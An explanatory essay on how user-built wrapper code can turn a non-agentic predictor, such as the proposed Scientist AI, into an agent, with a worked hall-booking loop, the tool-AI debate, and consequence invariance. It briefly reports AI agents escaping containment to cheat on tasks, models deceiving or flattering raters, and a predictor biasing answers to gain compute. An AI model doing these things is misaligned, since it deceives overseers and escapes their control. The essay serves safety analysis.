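# Turning a non-agentic predictor into an agent through user-built scaffolding

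## What a predictor is, what an agent is, and what a wrapper adds

In AI safety, a predictor is a system that takes a question, returns a probability or an answer, and does nothing else. Older writing calls it an oracle. An agent is a system that chooses actions in the world to bring about some outcomes over others. Many of the worst scenarios for advanced AI involve agents, so some researchers have proposed building very capable predictors instead. An acknowledged gap in this proposal is that anyone with access to a predictor can write a short program around it, and the two together will behave as an agent.

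Suppose an organiser needs a hall for a conference of two hundred people. She has a question-answering system with no internet connection and no record of earlier questions. Her program sends it a text containing the goal, an empty log and the question "What would a competent assistant with this goal do next?" The system answers that the assistant would search for halls in the city with two hundred seats. The program runs the search, copies the results into the log and sends the whole text again. This time the system drafts an e-mail to three of the halls. The program sends the e-mail, adds the replies to the log and repeats the process. After perhaps twenty rounds, the organiser has a booking. The question-answering system has produced twenty pieces of text and has not changed. The program around it is a wrapper, also called user-built scaffolding, and it supplies a goal, a memory, observations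 and the means to act.

### The three pillars of agency

Saying exactly what the wrapper added requires a definition of agency that has separate parts. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) bases agency on three pillars, each a matter of degree: affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. The definition is part of the paper's case for Scientist AI, a proposed predictor with no goals of its own.

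Affordances are the actions open to a system. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a non-technical overview of the design, gives examples of how widely they range. A scale can only display a weight, a chess robot can move pieces on a board, and a language model with internet access can send e-mail, query databases and run code. Bengio and colleagues place a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be highly intelligent but cannot act on the world, at the very bottom of the range.

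Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome in the world to another, all else being equal. A chess engine has it because it favours winning over losing. A classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, has no such preference if its training rewards it only for giving high probability to the correct category. It gains one if its designers give one category double weight, because it then leans towards an answer for a reason unrelated to the evidence.

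Intelligence covers learning, memory and the ability to reason from what one knows.

A system is agentic to the extent that it scores high on all three pillars. In 2025 Bengio and his co-authors claimed that the dangers they describe require all three, and that eliminating any one would therefore remove most of the risk of losing control. The 2026 overview claims only that removing one pillar substantially reduces the risk. This weaker claim is easier to defend because someone else can restore a missing pillar.

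Language models show how easily a predictor can become an agent. A model that has only learned to predict human text is not goal-directed on this definition, but Fornasiere and colleagues name three ways to make it so: further training on following instructions, reinforcement learning (training by reward), and scaffolding at deployment. The first two change the model itself, while scaffolding changes only its input text. At each turn the input states the goal, and the model outputs a sample of what a person with that goal would presumably have written.

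### What the wrapper supplies, item by item

A bare predictor has plenty of intelligence, no goal-directedness and very few affordances. The few it has come from people reading its answers and acting on them.

The goal is one line of text in the organiser's program. Bengio et al. point out that holding a goal requires some persistent state, since a system pursuing an arbitrarily chosen goal has to keep track of which goal was chosen. Here that state is the line of text, which the program repeats in every query.

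The agent's memory is the user's log, which the wrapper includes in full in every query. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, the mathematical treatment of Scientist AI, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) define their predictor as stateless, meaning that its output depends only on the current query and it keeps no writable memory between queries. They count this as an extra defence against strategies of the predictor's own that would need such a memory. It does not defend against a plan whose state is stored in the log, because the predictor receives that state again with each query.

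The observations are the search results and the replies from the halls. The 2025 paper warns that feeding them back in could give the combined system situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own place in the world and of what its earlier actions have done.

The search tool and the e-mail account provide the means to act. The predictor describes an action, and the program carries it out. If the predictor returns only probabilities, the program also needs a source of candidate steps, whose probabilities it can then compare.

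What the wrapper does not supply is most of the intelligence. That comes from the predictor, and it is the expensive part.

This division raises a problem for the Scientist AI design, which restricts two pillars of agency, affordances and goal-directedness. Restricting one is meant to be enough, and the other restriction is there for redundancy. That is a sound safety principle, and it helps if agency emerges by accident during training. It helps much less against a user, because an ordinary wrapper adds both missing pillars in the same few lines of code.

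In 2025, the designers themselves described how a user could build this loop, intentionally or inadvertently, by repeatedly asking Scientist AI what an agent would do to achieve a goal, executing the answers through external code and returning the new observations as inputs. The abstract of the 2026 mathematical paper also acknowledges that its guarantees do not rule out using the predictor as part of an agentic system. Nobody in this debate disputes that the loop can be built, but they disagree about how capable the result would be and how well anyone could restrain it.

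### Scientist AI: its parts, its uses and how far it has got

Scientist AI has two parts. An estimator takes a statement and a context and returns the probability that the statement is true. A generator produces hypotheses, explanations and chains of argument, and the estimator assigns probabilities to them. (Roughly the same pair appears in 2025 as an inference machine and a world model, and in the July 2026 paper as a Predictor and an Explainer.) For example, the estimator may at first give a poor estimate of the probability that a mathematical conjecture follows from the axioms. The generator then produces a proof sketch, the estimator assigns probabilities to the statements in it, and the final probability is an average over several such attempts.

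Only the estimator has to be neutral. Fornasiere and colleagues accept that the generator will sometimes produce misleading or self-serving arguments, and they rely on the estimator to discount them. They base this on the theory of proof systems, in which a limited but trustworthy verifier can use a proof from a powerful, untrusted source.

Scientist AI would also learn from text rewritten so that most sentences become records that somebody made a claim, which the researchers call contextualization. People write to persuade, entertain and coordinate, and a model trained on raw text picks up those habits along with the facts. After rewriting, "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward" becomes a record that the Flat Earth Society's web page stated this in 2025. Only direct measurements, the outputs of computations and proven statements would be written as plain facts. The estimator would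 treat the truth of each claim as an unknown and use all the evidence to work out its probability. If someone flooded the internet with flat-earth text, an ordinary model would become more likely to assert that the Earth is flat, while a model trained on the rewritten text would mainly learn more about the people who write such things.

According to LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the developer never trains the predictor to act in the world or to play a conversational role. Training must also never favour a predictor because of the effects of its answers, a property called consequence invariance.

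The predictor still contains knowledge of how agents behave. Bengio and colleagues want it to model other agents' planning and deception accurately without adopting their goals. A wrapper like the organiser's uses that knowledge.

The 2025 paper proposes three uses for Scientist AI. It could be a tool for human scientists, for example in medicine. It could be a guardrail that estimates the harm from another AI system's proposed action and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. It could also help researchers build still more capable AI safely, a job the paper describes as particularly dangerous to give to agents. The plan has a short track, in which developers fine-tune an existing language model into a guardrail, and a long track, in which they train the whole predictor from scratch to avoid an existing model's tendency to imitate humans.

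The work now takes place at LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio launched in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million in philanthropic funding. In March 2026 Fornasiere and colleagues described it as underway, with tests of each component at increasing scales. The mathematical paper of July 2026 states what contextualization must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it, and leaves empirical tests of several key assumptions to later work. Later that month LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components at scale. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, an admiring article about the project, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027 and that the first job will be the guardrail. Claims about what a wrapped Scientist AI could do are therefore about a design, and any measurements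 have to come from other systems, chiefly language models.

### The developer's scaffold and the user's wrapper

Engineers call almost any code around a model "scaffolding", and in this debate the word refers to two kinds of code with nearly opposite purposes. The 2025 paper uses it for the user's program that executes the predictor's answers. The July 2026 paper uses it for the developer's code, which calls the predictor and then releases the answer, withholds it or checks it for harm first. From here on, "wrapper" means the user's program and "developer's scaffold" means the developer's code.

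When a user reaches the predictor over the internet, each query passes from the wrapper through the developer's scaffold to the predictor, and the answer returns the same way. The developer's scaffold can replace the answer with a notice that there is no prediction. But it has access only to the queries and answers, because the e-mail account, the search tool and whatever else the wrapper controls run on the user's machine. A user who has her own copy of the predictor can leave out the developer's scaffold.

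A developer's scaffold can be active, just as a wrapper can. Bengio and colleagues allow the scaffold to call an untrusted agent alongside the guardrail, and they note that the whole system may then be agentic even though the predictor is not. They require the scaffold to choose among outputs by explicit criteria that people have audited, whereas nobody audits a wrapper built by an outside user.

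### Misuse and misalignment

A system is misaligned when it pursues goals that nobody gave it, or more broadly when its outputs steer events away from what its developers and users intend. Misuse is harm that a person intends. The safety case for Scientist AI covers danger that originates in the predictor itself. The theorem in the July 2026 paper bounds the chance that training produces a predictor whose release, even behind the guardrail, raises the risk of a specified harm too much. The paper expressly excludes the use of an honest predictor for harmful ends and the safety of agents that someone builds on top of it.

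The predictor's honesty does not protect against a wrapper with a destructive goal, and it may make the harm worse, because more accurate answers make the wrapper more effective.

A user can misuse a predictor without a wrapper. The 2025 paper gives bioweapon design and propaganda tailored to influence an election as things a user might ask about, one question at a time, and lists turning the predictor into an agent as a separate danger. The two dangers need different defences, because a filter can look for a dangerous recipe in a single answer, but an answer inside a wrapper may be as ordinary as a request to send an e-mail.

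Wrappers also make it harder to separate misuse from accident. A user may give her program a harmless goal, describe it carelessly and let it execute steps that she would have refused if she had read them. She could cause harm this way without intending to, even if the predictor had no hidden aim. Bengio and his co-authors also worry about malicious use, because a bad actor who turns the predictor into an unguarded agent for military or economic purposes could lose control of it. What follows is mainly about people who mean harm.

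### Probability, odds and log-odds

Arguments about guardrails use log-odds as a scale for risk. If an event has probability p, its odds are p/(1−p), the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 1% gives odds of 1 to 99, or about 0.0101, and log-odds of about −4.60. A probability of one half gives odds of 1 and log-odds of 0, so less likely events have negative log-odds and more likely events have positive log-odds.

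Suppose the probability of some disaster is 1% if the developer withholds an answer and 2% if the developer releases it. The odds go from 1/99 to 2/98, the log-odds from about −4.60 to −3.89, and the answer has added about 0.70. The same calculation for other starting points gives quite different results from a count in percentage points:

| Probability if withheld | Probability if released | Rise in percentage points | Rise in log-odds |
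|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million | 0.0001 | 0.69 |
| 1% | 2% | 1 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 51% | 1 | 0.04 |

For rare events, log-odds measure proportional change, so doubling a tiny risk counts about as much as doubling a small one. This suits catastrophes, which we hope are very unlikely to begin with. The scale also turns multiplication into addition, so each doubling of the odds adds 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2). Bengio and colleagues measure the harm from a single answer as the rise in the log-odds of a specified harmful event when the system releases the answer instead of withholding it. They use the same scale for everything the guarded predictor releases over a deployment.

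## The view that any capable predictor can be made into an agent by its users

The claim that users can turn any capable predictor into an agent is older than Scientist AI and older than today's language models. Its holders have mostly made it in passing, in e-mails, blog comments and short posts, usually in answer to someone who had proposed a machine that only gives advice. Assembled from those pieces, and in their own vocabulary where possible, the argument runs:

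1. A capable predictor can tell what would follow from an action, or what an agent with some goal would do.
2. Planning is largely a matter of such predictions, so a trivial "master" program can choose an action by asking the predictor and comparing its answers.
3. The same program can execute the action, feed back the result and ask again.
4. Therefore anyone who can question a capable predictor freely can have an agent, whatever its developer intended.

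Many of the same people add that someone is bound to build the agent, because agents are worth more than advisers. This claim about incentives could be wrong even if the argument above is right.

### From "tool AI" to Scientist AI

The "master" program comes from an e-mail exchange between Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011). Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, doubted the value of the Singularity Institute, a research group that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer, defended it. Karnofsky saw no reason why a very intelligent machine would have to act. It could resemble Google Maps, which works out a route and displays it but does not drive the car. He sketched the code for a program that goes through all possible actions, predicts the outcome of each from a fixed set of data, scores the outcome by what the user wants and keeps the action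 with the best score. The last line reports that action to the user.

Tallinn thought such a machine was inherently unstable, because someone could connect it to a trivial program that kept asking it questions and acting on the answers. His example was a program that repeatedly asks which data packets to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky's code is a clearer example. If a user replaces the line that reports the action with one that carries it out, and runs the program in a loop, she has an agent. When Tallinn asked whether this extension was trivial, Karnofsky answered "Probably though not definitely." He doubted that a program that could only send data would accomplish as much as a well-funded, able-bodied person.

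The discussion included misuse from the start. Karnofsky said the machine he imagined would be enormously dangerous because it would help its users get whatever they wanted. He worried more about a person using it to gain control of the world than about someone connecting it to a program with a senseless goal. Tallinn replied that such a person might also destroy the world by mistake, through a bug in the master program or an ambiguous question.

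In 2012 Karnofsky published his case for "tool AI", which *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces on the discussion site LessWrong. He wrote that a tool and an agent both begin by using the available data to calculate which action would maximise some quantity. The tool then summarises the calculation for the user, while the agent executes the action. Karnofsky found this reassuring because, as long as programmers can separate the calculation from what follows it, they can always choose to have the program summarise the result instead of acting on it.

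Whoever writes the second half of the program decides whether it executes the result of the calculation. If a developer sells access to the calculation, every customer writes her own second half, and some will have it execute the result. Commenters under the post raised similar objections, and one noted that people can use tools to build agents. Karnofsky had already considered a programmer who launches an agent to gain power. He argued that such a programmer would be ignoring the conventional wisdom about safety out of shortsighted greed, and that the right response would be security measures that stop people from launching unsafe agents. Karnofsky thus accepts that users can turn a tool into an agent, and leaves it to whoever controls access to prevent this.

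Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, argued in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that the tool itself would be hard to build and hard to make safe. He hardly mentioned wrappers. He found four "magical" components in Karnofsky's sketch, by which he meant parts whose workings nobody had explained: one that understands what the user wants, one that predicts the consequences of actions, one that finds a good plan without trying every possibility, and one that explains the plan to the user. He thought the explanation would be far from trivial, because a chess computer's actual reason for recommending a pawn move is a tree of billions of possible continuations.

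A user who converts Karnofsky's tool into an agent skips one of the four hard parts, because a wrapper does not need the explaining component. In that respect, the instruction "execute" is easier to write than "summarise".

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, argues that people have a motive to turn tools into agents because agents will be both more useful and more intelligent. Branwen also writes that he had thought the emergence of agent-like behaviour inside a tool was mostly theoretical, until he saw how well GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, could imitate agents after training only to predict text.

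The old argument returned in 2025 in the LessWrong discussion of the Scientist AI paper by Bengio and colleagues. One commenter objected to the paper's contrast between a goal-directed chess engine and a classifier without goals, because it would be easy to train a system to classify chess moves by quality. Such a classifier becomes an agent when somebody labels its outputs "moves" instead of "classifications", with no change inside the model. The wrapper is a very short program that lists the legal moves at each turn, perhaps thirty of them, runs the classifier on each one, and plays the move with the highest rating.

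The example is a little too convenient, because whoever labelled the training data built the aim of winning into the "quality" rating. A more neutral predictor would only estimate the probability that White wins after each move. The wrapper can still use those estimates to play either side, choosing the move with the highest estimate when it plays White and the lowest when it plays Black. The argument therefore still holds, and the user has a wider choice of goals.

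The same commenter made a stronger claim, that people can easily build an agent out of an oracle by accident, as soon as anything reliably connects its answers to the world. Another participant described someone asking an oracle what code to put into a robot and then installing it. A respondent, who noted that the paper's arguments represented Bengio's views and not the respondent's own, granted that a bit of scaffolding might turn such a system into an agent, but wrote that having the choice not to do so still makes an important difference. That choice matters when the developer is careful, but it helps much less against misuse, because the person making it has a harmful goal.

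By then the designers of Scientist AI had conceded that users could make it into an agent. Section 3.1.5 of their paper gives a loop like the organiser's as one way to misuse the system. Bengio and colleagues propose having another instance of Scientist AI check questions and answers for harm. They add that technical solutions alone cannot remove the risk, and call for legislation and international treaties.

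Their definitions also give some support to the second premise, because they describe planning as a special kind of reasoning that aims to predict which sequence of actions will be most successful. If that is right, a system that predicts well enough can already do most of what planning requires.

### Three ways to build the agent

The wrapper in the earlier conference hall example uses imitation queries, which ask what an agent with a given goal would do next. In each round, the wrapper carries out one answer and adds the result to the log. If the predictor returns only probabilities, the wrapper takes the candidate step that the assistant would most probably choose. Scientist AI might not need a separate source of candidates, since Bengio and colleagues suggest training its question-answering part to generate answers in proportion to their probabilities.

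An imitation query, which asks what a given person would do next, is the easiest construction to write because the predictor supplies both the proposal and the choice. The results depend on the person imitated, since an accurate prediction of a novice's next step includes the novice's mistakes. The user can ask about an expert instead, or about "the best negotiator in the city", but beyond some level of skill the predictor has no examples to learn from and has to extrapolate.

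Mistakes also accumulate. Branwen notes that a model trained only on records of expert behaviour does badly outside the situations that experts get into. Supervised models of the board game Go can struggle badly against some strategies that are so poor that no human in the training data played them. Suppose an imitating wrapper has a 1% chance of a mistake at each step, and that a mistake spoils that step and all the following ones. The expected number of spoiled steps in a job of length T is then at most about 0.01 × T²/2, which is half a step in a ten-step job and about fifty steps in a hundred-step job. A wrapper that detects its mistakes and recovers from them does much better, but how often wrapped models recover has to be measured.

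With consequence queries, the wrapper asks how likely an outcome is if it takes a given action, and does the choosing itself. Write a for a candidate action, o for an outcome and h for the history so far. The user assigns every outcome a number U(o), its utility, which states how much she wants it. The predictor supplies Q(o | do(a), h), its probability for the outcome if someone carries out the action after that history. The wrapper then selects

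a* = argmaxₐ Σₒ U(o) · Q(o | do(a), h)

which means that for each action it multiplies the utility of every outcome by its probability, adds up the products, and takes the action with the largest total.

The notation do(a) marks a question about intervening rather than observing. Organisers who telephone the manager of a hall may get the hall more often because many of them already know the manager. If so, a predictor that reported the success rate among callers would overestimate a stranger's chance of getting the hall by calling. The wrapper needs a prediction of what would happen if this particular organiser called. Scientist AI would be well suited to such questions because its explanations are causal models. Bengio and colleagues consider the ability to answer hypothetical questions valuable for safety.

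Suppose the organiser's wrapper compares three actions, and the predictor gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 of securing a hall. If she also cares about the price, the wrapper queries the predictor separately about cheap and expensive bookings.

| Candidate action | Cheap booking | Expensive booking | Any booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post a request on a noticeboard | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| E-mail three public halls | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
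| Telephone a hotel | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

If getting any booking has a utility of 1 and not getting one has a utility of 0, the totals equal the probabilities in the last column, and the wrapper telephones the hotel. If an expensive booking is instead worth only 0.4, the noticeboard still scores 0.2, but the e-mails score 0.4 + 0.04 = 0.44 and the hotel drops to 0.1 + 0.24 = 0.34, so the wrapper sends the e-mails. The predictor returned the same probabilities in both cases, so the wrapper's choice changed only because the utilities on the user's machine did.

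A single choice like this takes few queries. For a job of ten steps with five candidates at each, a wrapper that settles each step before considering the next needs 5 × 10 = 50 queries, which take 50 seconds at one query per second. A wrapper that compares every possible ten-step sequence has to evaluate 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 sequences, which takes about 113 days at the same rate.

With the fast method, a good first step may look bad by itself. Paying a deposit, for example, reduces the budget and does not provide a hall that day. The wrapper can request the probability of final success instead, but this depends on the nine steps after the deposit, so the question has to specify who will take them and how competently. As a precaution, the Scientist AI design allows for predictions about an imagined world where Scientist AI does not exist or has no influence. In that world, no Scientist AI guides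 the later steps, but a user could probably get around this by describing them as the work of a competent assistant.

The wrapper can also compromise between the two extremes. If it keeps the three most promising partial plans at every stage, it needs 5 queries for the first step and 15 for each of the other nine, or 140 in all. Yudkowsky similarly observed that Google Maps, Karnofsky's favourite example, does not check every route. A programmer building such a service would start with a search method that uses rough estimates of the remaining distance, and would accept a route somewhat worse than the best if that made the search fast enough.

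The remaining way to build an agent is to ask the predictor for a complete list of steps toward a goal, which the user or her program then carries out in order. This takes one query and no loop. But the predictor gets no observations while the steps are carried out, so the plan has to be right in advance. If each of ten steps independently has a 0.9 probability of working, the whole plan succeeds with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A wrapper that detects a failed step and retries it once, with the same chance of success, raises the probability to 0.99 for each step and about 90% for the whole plan.

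This difference may be why the respondent on LessWrong worried much less about asking for a plan than about a scaffolded loop. The respondent wrote that such a loop could in principle easily produce dangerous agency, as reinforcement learning over long tasks can. The other person in the exchange found the respondent's view plausible but not certain.

*Tools want to become agents*, a short post on the same site, gives a reason for doubt. The best plan makes the most effective use of the resources its user controls, and one of those resources is the AI itself. A very good plan for filling a conference hall might therefore begin by telling the user to connect the predictor to an e-mail account and consult it after every reply. A user who follows that advice ends up with the loop anyway. The argument requires only that the predictor accurately identify which plan would work best, not that it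 want to become an agent, as the title suggests.

In practice, a programmer would mix these methods. She could ask for an outline of the whole job, use imitation queries to generate five possible next steps, and rank those steps with consequence queries.

### What the argument requires of the predictor and the user

The claim is too strong unless "capable" is taken to exclude many predictors. A program that predicts tides cannot predict what a conference organiser would do next, and even the classifier of chess moves can become an agent only at chess. To support a general agent, a predictor must predict either how people with goals behave or what their actions lead to, across many areas of life.

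A developer could perhaps leave knowledge of what actions do out of a narrow scientific tool, but leaving it out of Scientist AI would defeat one of the system's main purposes. As a guardrail, Scientist AI answers consequence queries in which the outcome is harm. A predictor that can answer these queries for a wide range of actions must contain a great deal of knowledge about their effects, and a user who may ask about other outcomes can use the same knowledge for her own ends.

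The predictor may still have gaps in its knowledge. Branwen argues that data from routine human activity have large gaps because people avoid the most catastrophic mistakes, which leaves no record of their consequences. A wrapper that compares thousands of unusual actions will tend to include some that fall in those gaps. It will also tend to select actions whose success the predictor has overestimated, because those have the highest estimates. A predictor that reports its uncertainty, as Scientist AI is supposed to do, would reduce this problem but not remove it.

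The need for good candidates is a more serious difficulty. The formula for consequence queries only ranks the actions it receives, so it cannot help if none of them is good. Yudkowsky gave the example of the Rubik's Cube, where a computer can work out exactly what any sequence of turns does, but this doesn't show which sequences to try. By his account, it took fifteen years to prove that some position needs at least twenty moves, and another fifteen to come up with a program that solves every position in twenty or fewer. When he wrote, nobody had a practical way to compute the shortest solution for every position.

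How much this matters depends on whether the user can detect partial success. Suppose only one candidate in a thousand is useful. If the wrapper can recognise a useful step, it finds one after a thousand queries on average and ten after ten thousand, which a computer can easily handle. If only a complete sequence of ten steps gives any sign of success, the average rises to 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, which no search could get through. Branwen describes the same problem with a robot arm that moves at random, which may never grip anything and so produces no successes to learn from.

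Imitation queries fill much of this gap, because a predictor that can forecast what competent people do can supply sensible candidates for jobs they already do. Scientist AI's generator might supply more. The argument is therefore most convincing for familiar work, such as booking halls or writing ordinary software. It is weaker for plans nobody has carried out, where good candidates are rare and imitation offers little guidance. Yudkowsky's example suggests a way forward even there, since people solved the cube by writing a search program, and a wrapper could query its predictor for such a program. That would require the predictor to be good at original computer science, which is much harder than predicting an assistant's next e-mail.

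Karnofsky's 2011 doubt about execution is still relevant, because a wrapper can act only through the accounts, money and machines that its user connects to it. Much work is now done by computer, and Bengio and colleagues observe that the leader of an organisation could do the whole job remotely. For physical tasks, the wrapper can hire people or give instructions to people who are already inclined to follow them. Google Maps is an example of the latter, although Karnofsky chose it as the model of a tool that does not act. Branwen notes that so many drivers follow its directions that it changes the traffic it reports on.

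Easy execution also requires that mistakes do little harm. The loop works so well in the example because the organiser wastes only one e-mail when a hall declines. If an attempt destroys equipment, or alerts someone who would stop the project, the wrapper cannot use trial and error and has to depend on the predictor's foresight. A user with a harmful goal will often be in this position.

### Whether competition rewards the people who build wrappers

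Branwen argues that people will want to build wrappers and that those who refuse will be at a competitive disadvantage. The economic part of his case rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process speeds up when one of its steps gets faster. If a person takes up a share s of each round's time, removing that person speeds up the process by a factor of 1/(1−s). In Branwen's example, a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, so the firm could double the program's speed by removing the supervisor.

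The pressure to leave the organiser out of the loop grows as predictors get faster. Suppose the predictor needs 5 seconds per step and she spends 55 seconds reading and approving each answer. Automatic execution makes the loop 12 times faster. If a new predictor needs only 1 second, automatic execution makes it 56 times faster. Tallinn listed the same pressure in 2011, when he expected rival groups to minimise the time their machines spent waiting for people.

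Branwen also thinks that human involvement eventually stops improving results. In "advanced chess", where humans and computers play as teams, the humans at first chose most of the moves. Around 2007, by his account, teams began to lose more and more often because of their human members' mistakes, some as trivial as a wrong click. More generally, he argues, people want results and accept advice only as a substitute, just as they would rather be at their destination than have excellent directions to it. Yudkowsky had made a related point against Karnofsky, that most software already acts without human approval, such as the software that adjusts a car's fuel mixture.

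Branwen also claims that agents learn better than tools because they can choose which data to learn from, which experiments to run and how long to think about a problem. An agent can also decline to act, so he thinks it should never do worse than a tool, given enough data to learn when acting does not help. This fits the wrapper argument less well than the other part of his case, because many of these advantages arise during training and a wrapper does not change the predictor's training. If Branwen is right, a well-funded competitor would train an agent outright and ignore Scientist AI. Wrapping would appeal mainly to people who cannot afford to train a strong agent or get access to one. But his own remark about GPT-3 suggests that prediction from a fixed body of text can achieve more than this part of his essay implies.

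A better objection to the economic claim is that Branwen's examples mostly show machines taking over narrow jobs with a fixed set of permitted actions. A trading program can buy and sell, and a chess program can move pieces. Competition has removed people from those jobs without producing a general planner that may do anything to reach its goal. K. Eric Drexler, whose 2019 report on AI services Branwen lists among his links, holds that narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency. Speed can also make failures expensive. Branwen mentions the trading firm Knight Capital, whose losses mounted while people struggled to understand what had gone wrong. A company that has to pay for such failures may prefer to keep a person in the loop, and Branwen accepts that regulation and the fear of disasters can slow adoption or stop it.

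This objection weakens the prediction that open-ended agents will replace tools everywhere, but has less force against the expectation that many people will try to build them. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, observes that AI laboratories are deliberately making their systems more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. *LLMs as a planning overhang* expects people to build agents anyway, since researchers love making things, and warns that good planning tools will speed agents up once agents exist. It tentatively favors the reverse of the Scientist AI strategy, suggesting that it may be better to develop agents sooner and planning tools more slowly, so that less planning ability is available to the first influential agents.

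One user with a harmful goal may be enough for misuse, whatever most companies find profitable. Karnofsky expected in 2011 that the first reckless and unethical person to switch on such a machine would probably win. He imagined that, if he were that person, he would ask the machine to show him a fast and reliable plan for taking over the world. The last thing he would want was for it to rewrite itself and act on its own. If he was right, the most dangerous users may prefer a whole plan that they can read to a wrapper that runs without them.

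## The view that the agency lies in the wrapper and not in the predictor

Bengio and colleagues accept that a user can turn Scientist AI into an agent. The best reply on their behalf is that the agency then belongs to the user's program, which holds the goal and chooses the actions, and that this is far safer than a goal hidden inside the predictor. They build their own system on this principle in their mathematical paper of July 2026. They put any agency the system needs into explicit code around the predictor, where people can audit it, and their training method aims to leave the predictor with no preference about what happens.

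### Predicting an agent and being one

A predictor needs a detailed model of lying to forecast a fraudster's next lie, but it can make that forecast without lying itself. Asked whether the fraudster will tell his victim that the money is safe, it might return 0.95. That is an honest estimate based on the evidence, even though the fraudster's statement is false.

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if its answers depend only on its data, its starting assumptions and the kind of model it is, and not on any preference about what the answers will cause. An honest predictor can still be wrong if it has too little data or computing power. An agent in the same position could give the same answers to almost every question but distort the few where a different answer would bring about something it prefers. Testing can easily miss those few, so the case for Scientist AI depends mainly on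 how its developers train it.

In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk on the design, Bengio (2025) compares the ideal predictor to the laws of physics. A very good simulator of those laws would calculate where a falling rock lands without preferring that it hit or miss the person below. He calls a system "agentic" only if it reaches its goals robustly, despite chance and even opponents.

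In the LessWrong discussion of the 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues, the commenter who proposed the chess-move classifier thought this distinction was too sharp. They worried that a model trained to predict deceptive agents might apply that knowledge to itself by analogy. The respondent agreed that nobody understands these systems well enough to rule out an agent arising by accident, but thought it much less likely when training does not reward outcomes.

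### Goals in code and goals from training

Today's language models are an example of what the designers want to avoid. In September 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents escaped containment to cheat on tasks, Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* traced such behaviour to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to imitate text by people who were pursuing goals. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* gives the example of a text whose writer wants to destroy the world, from which a model can pick up both the habit of pursuing goals and a bad goal. In the second, the developer rewards the model for behaviour that human raters approve of. Nobody specifies exactly what that behaviour is, and a model can win approval by flattering or deceiving the raters.

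A goal that arises this way is not written down anywhere, and the developer may discover it only when something goes wrong. The conference organiser's goal is a line of text in her program. If she deletes it, the agent is gone, and the same predictor can answer someone else's question about tides. The strongest part of the reply is that a goal inside the model, unlike hers, would be present in every copy and every use.

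Readable goals help an organisation supervise its own systems and help an honest user find her mistakes, but the developer cannot read a harmful goal on someone else's machine.

The LessWrong respondent who valued the choice not to build a wrapper placed training methods on a spectrum. At one end is a system trained to raise a company's stock price by taking many actions per second over several years, which would almost certainly be a powerful agent. Reinforcement learning for current language models is some way from that end, since it also rewards outcomes but over shorter tasks. At the other end, the training objective depends only on the system's outputs. A hospital could use a predictor trained this way for diagnosis and never build a wrapper for it, whereas the stock-price system would already be an agent without one. Another participant cautioned that if pure prediction needs more computation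 to reach the same ability, the extra computation might bring back some of the agency.

Other users need not be as restrained as the hospital. If each of a thousand users independently had a one in a thousand chance of building a harmful wrapper, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

### Consequence invariance

The reply assumes that the predictor has no goals of its own. The main safeguard for this assumption is consequence invariance. Under it, the training objective, the training updates and the developer's choice among saved versions may not favour a predictor for the effects of its answers, whether those effects are real, predicted or only desired.

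Suppose a developer spends a month publishing forecasts from two versions of a predictor that fit the training data equally well. One version's warnings about banks frighten depositors, who withdraw their money and make the warnings come true. If she keeps the version with the smaller errors that month, she has unintentionally selected it for its influence. Consequence invariance requires her to compare the two on fixed data instead. In his talk, Bengio gave a more alarming case, in which a predictor selected for low error after deployment learns to bias its answers so that engineers give it more computing power. He also wants to rule out training that rewards a predictor merely for anticipating such effects.

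The predictor may still learn about consequences. Training can penalise it for assigning an outcome a 10% probability when the evidence supports 40%, even if the outcome depends on the predictor's own answer. To penalise such errors without rewarding influence, Fornasiere and colleagues would ask during training how likely an event would be if the system output a given number, and repeat the question for different numbers. They say getting accurate answers to these hypothetical questions is an open problem.

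Sometimes publishing a forecast can change the outcome, so that several different forecasts would each be correct if published. A forecast of 5% for a bank run might leave depositors calm and keep the chance at 5%, while a forecast of 90% might start a panic that makes it 90%. Accuracy alone cannot decide between these forecasts. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to the developer's scaffold, which has to follow explicit criteria, such as choosing the forecast with the lower predicted harm. The preference about the future is then in code, as the reply requires.

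The formal definition is about relabelling the future. Let σ be a relabelling of possible worlds that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, for example one that swaps heads and tails in every future coin toss. (A prior probability is one assigned before seeing the data.) A predictor Q is consequence-invariant if

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

for every such σ, every question y and every context x, provided the relabelled question is also one it can answer. It therefore has to treat two futures alike when neither the past nor the prior distinguishes them. A training process is consequence-invariant if relabelling the predictor before and after an update does not change the probability of that update.

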